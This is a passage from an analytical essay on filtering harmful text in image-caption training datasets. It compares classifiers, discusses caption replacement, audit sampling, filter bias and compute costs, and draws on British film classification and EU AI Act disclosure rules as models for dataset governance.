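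Accuracy also falls when the material changes. Mei and colleagues took a model trained on Hateful Memes and tested it on memes about Covid-19 and politics. It got 48.5% right, while the same model trained on memes of that kind got 79.1%. Their own method reached 81.9% by comparing each new meme with labelled examples. A classifier trained on memes might therefore do poorly on alt-text until someone labels a sample of real image-text pairs.

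### Which harms each filter covers

A developer who combines several filters also has to check that their categories match. Detoxify reads captions, and LlavaGuard, the model that Kanjula and colleagues used, examines images. The last column shows what Kiela and colleagues counted as hateful when they judged image and text together:

| Kind of harm | Detoxify (text) | LlavaGuard (image) | Hateful Memes (both together) |
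|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Yes | Yes, with nudity as a separate category | No |
| Attacks on a group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insults to an individual | Yes | Yes, as harassment | Only if based on race, religion, disability or a similar characteristic |
| Violence | Threats only | Yes | Only as part of an attack on a group |
| Self-harm | No | Yes | No |
| Crime, weapons and drugs | No | Yes | No |
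| Animal cruelty and disasters | No | Yes | No |

If someone captioned a photograph of a bridge with advice on suicide, Detoxify would read the caption but has no category for such advice. It might still flag the caption as generally toxic, but polite advice would probably score low. LlavaGuard has a category for self-harm but applies it to the image, which shows only a bridge. The same mismatch between a tool's categories and the medium it checks complicated the LAION audit.

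A joint classifier trained only on Hateful Memes would not fill these gaps, because the dataset excludes nudity, self-harm and slurs. It would need separate filters for them. LlavaGuard's policy makes exceptions for educational, informational and artistic material, while Detoxify's scores include no such exceptions.

### Replacing the caption

Developers can avoid judging alt-text by discarding it and having a model describe the image instead, which removes any slur that appeared only in the alt-text. In *MONET*, one of the four captioning models writes a short description like a typical user's prompt, and the other three each write a detailed paragraph.

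New captions can, however, reproduce writing that appears in the image. MONET shows captions for a botanical diagram in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite copied out the title and most of the labels. A model that does this could also copy an insult from a T-shirt or a meme, even if the original alt-text left it out. Developers should therefore run a text filter over the new captions as well.

The new text can also be wrong. On the same diagram, another model, ShareGPT4V-7B, misread the label "internode" as "intermodal cell". That mistake is harmless, but a similar one about a person might not be. Machine-written captions are also less varied than alt-text, according to *Sieve* (2024). MONET's makers used several captioning models partly because relying on one can make an image generator worse at following unusual prompts.

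Sharma and colleagues had tried a milder remedy in 2018. Their software kept the structure of the alt-text but replaced names with general terms and removed dates and places. A caption reporting that Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart had attended a premiere in Deauville became "actors attend the premiere at festival". They did this to make the captions easier to learn, but it also prevents a model from learning to attach names to strangers. A model they trained on the original names described a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes as Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. The same software would remove a woman's name from an abusive caption about her, but it might leave the abuse in place.

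*MONET* calls machine captioning "widely adopted", but there is no count of how many 2026 datasets use it. MONET's own two largest sources, LAION and COYO, came with alt-text, a collection of 14.6 million Flickr images already had machine-written captions, and another collection of 9.6 million images had no captions. Alt-text therefore still circulates widely, including in MONET itself.

### Video with speech

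A video filter has to check the soundtrack as well as the picture. A simple version would score one frame per second with an image classifier, transcribe the speech with speech-recognition software, and score the transcript with a text classifier. Matching the frames to the words by time would then allow a joint model to score each scene together with its dialogue.

A union rule works badly over so many frames. A two-hour film has 7,200 frames at one a second. If the image classifier wrongly flags just one harmless frame in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

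$$1-0.999^{7200}\approx 99.9\%$$

Neighbouring frames look alike, so the mistakes would cluster and the true chance would be lower. Still, a single flagged frame is poor evidence about a film. It makes more sense to use the flags to choose which scenes a person should watch, as the BBFC did with the HBO Max catalogue.

A transcript also loses information that raters rely on. The ten uses of the c-word in *Moffie* would look much the same in a transcript whether a drill sergeant screamed them or friends said them as a joke. A transcript may also omit screams, gunshots and sexual noises, a problem that Turner raised in Ohio in 1928. A model that processes audio directly could use tone of voice, but testing it would require recordings of the same words in different tones, much like the benign confounders in Hateful Memes.

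### Computing costs

Joint classification of billions of pairs takes a lot of computation. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* measures this computation in tokens, the small units in which models process text and images. Claude Opus 4.6 used 95,842 tokens to judge the 354 memes, or about 270 per meme, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 489,911, or nearly 1,400 per meme. At those rates, judging all 2.3 billion pairs in LAION-2B-en would take between 0.6 and 3.2 trillion tokens.

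Writing new captions also takes a lot of compute. MONET took about 175,000 GPU-hours to build, and captioning accounted for 79% of that, or nearly five seconds of GPU time for each of its 103.8 million images. Captioning LAION-2B-en the same way would take around three million GPU-hours.

A developer can avoid most of this computation by running a small text classifier over every caption and replacing only those it flags. The audit of LAION-2B-en implies that about 5.4 million images that pass the image filter have hateful captions. Replacing those captions would take around 7,200 GPU-hours at MONET's rate and would keep the images in the dataset.

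The same shortcut does not work for harmful combinations. If a filter that needs little compute selects which pairs go to a joint model that needs more, it will leave out pairs whose image and text each look harmless alone, including the skunk and tumbleweed examples. A developer could instead run the joint model on a random sample. If the model and a human reviewer find almost no hateful combinations among 100,000 pairs, checking the other two billion may not be worth the money.

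### What text filters remove by mistake

*DataComp* still produced a strong dataset after losing 19% of the pairs. It kept only a small part of the remaining pool for its best model, DataComp-1B, which recognised objects more accurately than OpenAI's CLIP. But a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whose captions were removed.

Text filters are likely to remove a disproportionate share of dialect, since the bias against African-American English that Davidson and colleagues found with tweets could also affect captions. Conceptual Captions used a blunter rule, discarding any text that contained a word too rare in English Wikipedia. That would remove many misspelled slurs, but also regional words, slang and terms from minority cultures that are rare in Wikipedia.

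Text classifiers may also flag reclaimed words. Dykes on Bikes is a lesbian motorcycle group that rides in Pride parades, and an accurate caption for a photograph of it contains a word that many people still use as an insult. Captions that report abuse may be flagged too, since a museum's description of a racist poster may have to quote it. A model that judges image and text together could use the parade or the museum as context, although nobody seems to have measured whether this helps with alt-text.

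Kiela and colleagues worried that a classifier might learn to associate words like "black" and "white" with hate, which was one reason they added benign confounders. Dataset builders could test a text filter in the same way, by changing one word in harmless captions, such as "a married couple at the beach" to "a lesbian couple at the beach", and comparing how often the filter flags each version. A large difference would be a reason to raise the threshold for captions with that word or to have a person review them. The test needs only a few thousand captions and no abusive material.

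Machine-written captions avoid false alarms of this kind but can lose the same information. A captioning model cannot reliably infer from a photo of two women at the beach that they are married, so it will probably describe them as friends or simply as two women.

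## Rules, labels and disclosure for classifying every channel

Text filters and joint classifiers help only if somebody runs them on all the text that a model will learn from and lets outsiders check the results. British film distributors already work under detailed rules of this kind. Four of them would suit datasets with fairly small changes:

| Requirement | Who would do the work | Evidence of compliance |
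|---|---|---|
| Examine every channel | The dataset's builder, using software, with people reading a random sample | A score, or the word "unexamined", for every channel of every pair |
| Publish criteria for each harm and channel | The builder, with a panel that includes people whom the harm targets | A dated document with definitions, real examples and figures for how often readers agreed |
| Give reasons with each result | Software in clear cases, people in borderline ones | The harm, the channel and the detector's version beside every flag |
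| Check again after a change | Whoever makes the change, even if they only replace or translate captions | Hashes of the image and caption that match those from the last check |

The reasons would work like a film's content descriptors, except that they would also name the channel.

### Which channels to examine

The BBFC requires the final edit of a disc with the final sound mix. It classifies any English dub of a foreign-language film as well as the subtitles. Audio commentaries need a rating too. It ignores foreign-language tracks on an English film, presumably because few British viewers will use them. It also exempts audio description for blind viewers, provided it consists of "very simple and short descriptions of the action on screen".

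Alt-text has the same purpose as audio description, so a dataset builder who copied these exemptions would skip the channel that most needs checking. Ignoring foreign languages would also be a mistake, because a multilingual model learns from them. A safer rule would exempt a channel only if nobody will train on it. The builder of a public dataset can't know that, so they have to check everything in the release, including old alt-text kept alongside newer machine-written captions.

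Text inside images needs a separate check. When Birhane and colleagues looked through LAION's images by hand, they found an overwhelming number of screenshots, but they lacked the resources to calculate the exact share.

Film regulation has a precedent for judging image and text together. A DVD sleeve is a still picture with a few words on it, much like an image-text pair. Under a voluntary industry scheme, a committee reviews sleeves before they reach the shops, and its guidelines list the "combination of images and text" among the things to consider.

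### New versions and random checks

The BBFC tells distributors to assess each version of a work that has different pictures or sound. If the board has rated a film for cinemas within the past six months, the distributor can sometimes get a disc rating without a second viewing. The BBFC picks some of these releases at random and checks whether they match the cinema version. If one does not, the board may withdraw the rating and ask the distributor to take the release off sale. Ratings can also go out of date when the rules change. The BBFC (2015) listed new guidelines and laws among the factors in deciding whether to watch a re-released film again.

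When a caption in a dataset is replaced, the image score stays valid, but the caption score and the pair score do not. Someone who translates 100 million captions would have to repeat the text and joint checks on all of them, but could skip the image check.

Random checks need surprisingly few captions. Suppose that an auditor reads $n$ captions chosen at random and finds nothing harmful. The highest harmful share $p$ that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

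$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that fewer than one caption in 10,000 is harmful, the auditor has to read 30,000 captions without finding a harmful one, whether the dataset has ten million pairs or two billion. At five seconds a caption, this would take about 42 hours. A dataset as large as LAION-2B-en could pass this test and still contain more than 200,000 harmful captions, so a strict standard for such a dataset would need a bigger sample.

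### One record, two developers

Imagine a photograph of a family in headscarves at a railway station, with the alt-text "Send them back where they came from". The same words could appear on a page about returning shoes. A record for this pair might contain the following invented scores, with two text detectors because detectors often disagree:

| Kind of harm | Image | Caption, detector A | Caption, detector B | Image and caption together |
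|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hate | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Violence | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The record would also give the caption's language and origin, the two hashes, the detectors' versions and the date of the check. The recorded reason might be "hate, from image and caption together; two of three readers agreed".

The developer of a children's illustration tool could drop every pair with any score above 0.1. That would remove this pair, which has four scores above the threshold. It would also remove many harmless pairs. The developer could probably do without them, but someone should check what was removed. Birhane and colleagues warn that filtering without attention to context can erase marginalised identities, and an illustration tool trained on almost no pictures of families in headscarves would serve children poorly.

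The developer of a hate-speech detector needs such pairs, and might collect every pair with a hate score above 0.2 in any column, ask people to label them, and train on the labels. The family's photograph would stay in as an example of hate. The same caption beside a photograph of shoes would also be useful, as a harmless example.

If the record had only the image column, the pair would look harmless to both developers. The first would train on it, and the second could not find it.

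### Raw scores or removal

Birhane and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement, in which builders publish the raw scores of several detectors, covering both images and text, and users choose their own thresholds. In their example, a developer building a picture generator for children's stories may want to filter more strictly than someone making stock photographs. They argue that anyone who fixes a threshold in advance assumes that the same amount of unsafe content is acceptable for every purpose.

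They also want builders to show what different thresholds remove, because users learn little from accuracy alone. The scores are of little use without this information, since a score of 0.5 from one detector may correspond to mostly harmful captions and the same score from another to mostly harmless ones.

The main objection to tags is that users can ignore them, as anyone training on the original LAION-5B could. After withdrawing that dataset, LAION could only urge people to delete their copies or clean them, and eight months later it was still urging laboratories to switch to the new version. Published scores can also help people who want the worst material find it, since anyone can sort a file by score.

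LAION moved from tagging towards removal in the new versions, and users now have to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. But removal needs a threshold too, and LAION chose 0.45 for its stricter version by looking at images from earlier copies of the dataset. Removal also destroys evidence, since Birhane and colleagues could count hateful captions only because LAION had left them in.

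Whether to tag or remove material depends on what it is. A tag does not protect a child whose private details are in the dataset. When Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might expose such details, LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every link that matched. Removal seems right in that case, and even more clearly right for illegal images.

For text that is lawful but hateful, scores are more useful, as long as the ordinary download leaves out the high-scoring pairs and users have to apply for them. A careless developer would then get less of the harmful data instead of more. LAION's two versions come close to this, but the stricter one still depends on the image score alone.

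### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of what they trained it on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form.

Section 3.2 of the form, on illegal content, has one box for a "general description of measures taken", with blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" if the data is likely to include illegal material, particularly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. Companies need not reveal trade secrets, and the section does not distinguish text from images. A company that had screened only its images could presumably write that it had used a classifier to remove illegal content, without mentioning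 that it had not screened the text.

Section 1.3 of the same form does make the distinction. Companies tick text, image, audio or video, choose one of three broad size ranges for each, and describe the types of content. The Commission could fix section 3.2 by adding the same rows to it.

The form also requires a company to name each large public dataset it used and provide a link if there is one. A reader could then find out that a model was trained on LAION's data and look up how LAION filtered it. But the section on synthetic data excludes AI-written descriptions of images, so a developer who had replaced every caption with one would not have to report it there. A company that trains its model further on new data has to update the summary, normally every six months.

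The form covers only illegal content, so it leaves out captions that are vicious but legal. Only those who release models have to fill it in, so LAION does not have to do so merely for publishing a dataset.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four summaries published by January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Of the five documents they graded, those from the Swiss AI Initiative and the image-generation company Bria AI scored 100% for transparency in the part of the form that includes illegal content. The score reflects how well they answered the Commission's questions, none of which is about captions. The researchers also found free-text answers hard to compare and wanted a more structured form.

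More summaries may have appeared since the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

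A newer EU rule does name particular channels, but it concerns what a system produces. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual or intimate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person without consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A related ban covers child sexual abuse material. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains that this ban applies to systems built to produce such material and to those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because they lack adequate safeguards.

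A developer might screen training data, including captions, as one of those safeguards, but INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting such material, describes no duty to do so. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site.

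European data protection authorities have come closer to a rule about text. In July 2026 their joint board, the EDPB, issued a consultation draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft recommends filters that keep certain categories of personal data out of a collection, followed by "syntax-based" filters, which would look for text patterns such as telephone numbers. It also recommends validating personal data before training. These measures could help a woman named in a false and obscene caption, but they usually wouldn't cover a slur that names nobody.

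### Who chooses the criteria

The BBFC consults thousands of people every four or five years, whereas LAION chose its 0.45 threshold itself and took its keywords from child-protection organisations. Their expertise is a sensible guide to illegal material, but it doesn't determine how offensive an ethnic joke is.

The Commission also consulted, receiving more than 430 responses before it drafted its form, and comments on the draft approach from 111 organisations and individuals, including AI companies, copyright owners and academics. But Blankvoort and colleagues complain that the final drafting was done in private, so they could not find out why the form included some questions and left out other plausible ones.

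A consultation on captions could show people a few hundred real image-caption pairs and ask which they would accept in different uses, such as a children's tool, a search engine and a hate-speech detector, though they would disagree. The BBFC accepts that a person's reaction to a word depends on age, gender, race, background and beliefs. It still has to give each film a single rating, but a dataset builder can record the disagreement, for example that two in three readers called a caption hateful, and let developers decide how much agreement they need.

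Majority opinion would be a poor guide to captions that insult a small group, because most readers might miss the insult. The dataset builder would have to survey enough members of that group and publish their answers separately. The builder would also have to consult in several languages, since captions in a worldwide dataset insult people whom a British survey would never reach.

### Closed datasets and the cost of audits

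None of this works if outsiders can't see the data. Birhane and colleagues cite Google's ALIGN and the private dataset behind OpenAI's CLIP as examples of datasets that independent auditors can't inspect. LAION has attracted so much criticism partly because it published its data, and that gives companies a reason to keep theirs secret.

The Pennsylvania courts let censors reject a film whose distributor withheld the dialogue. A milder rule for datasets would put a public label, "captions not examined", on any model whose developer refuses an audit. Companies could also let auditors work on company computers and publish only the results. Publishing the share of harmful captions left after filtering would reveal very little about how a company selects its data, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for withholding that figure.

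Limited storage and computing power are a more serious obstacle for auditors outside the large companies. LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues sampled its captions because they lacked the computing power to check them all. They encourage companies to audit themselves but consider independent audits more credible. They also want regulators and funders to give auditors computing time.

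The BBFC covers its costs by charging the distributors whose films it rates. A fee on companies that train large models could fund dataset audits in the same way, although auditors funded by these fees would have some reason to be lenient. A first audit need not cost much, since two people could each read 30,000 captions in little more than a week.

### The danger of a censor's powers

If a government body could refuse training data, as the BBFC can refuse a video, it could decide which lawful opinions models learn about. The early film censors' treatment of politics and industrial relations gives little reason to trust such a body with that power. The Commission avoids this danger by limiting its form to illegal content, but this leaves most decisions about hateful captions to the companies.

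Rating bodies also allow appeals. A distributor who dislikes a BBFC rating can ask for a free reconsideration within 42 days. For a disc, the distributor can also pay £2,500 plus tax to appeal to an independent committee, which refunds the payment if the appeal succeeds completely. Either step can lead to a stricter result.

Copying this procedure would help the wrong party, because a dataset's builder has no reason to contest the removal of one caption. The people with reason to object are those whose dialect or community has largely disappeared from the data, and few of them will know it has. They would need a way to challenge the filter itself, for instance by showing that it removes captions about them far more often than similar captions about other people. Builders could make such challenges possible by publishing how many pairs each filter removed, broken down by language and by a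 list of identity words, and by keeping the lawful pairs they removed where auditors can read them.
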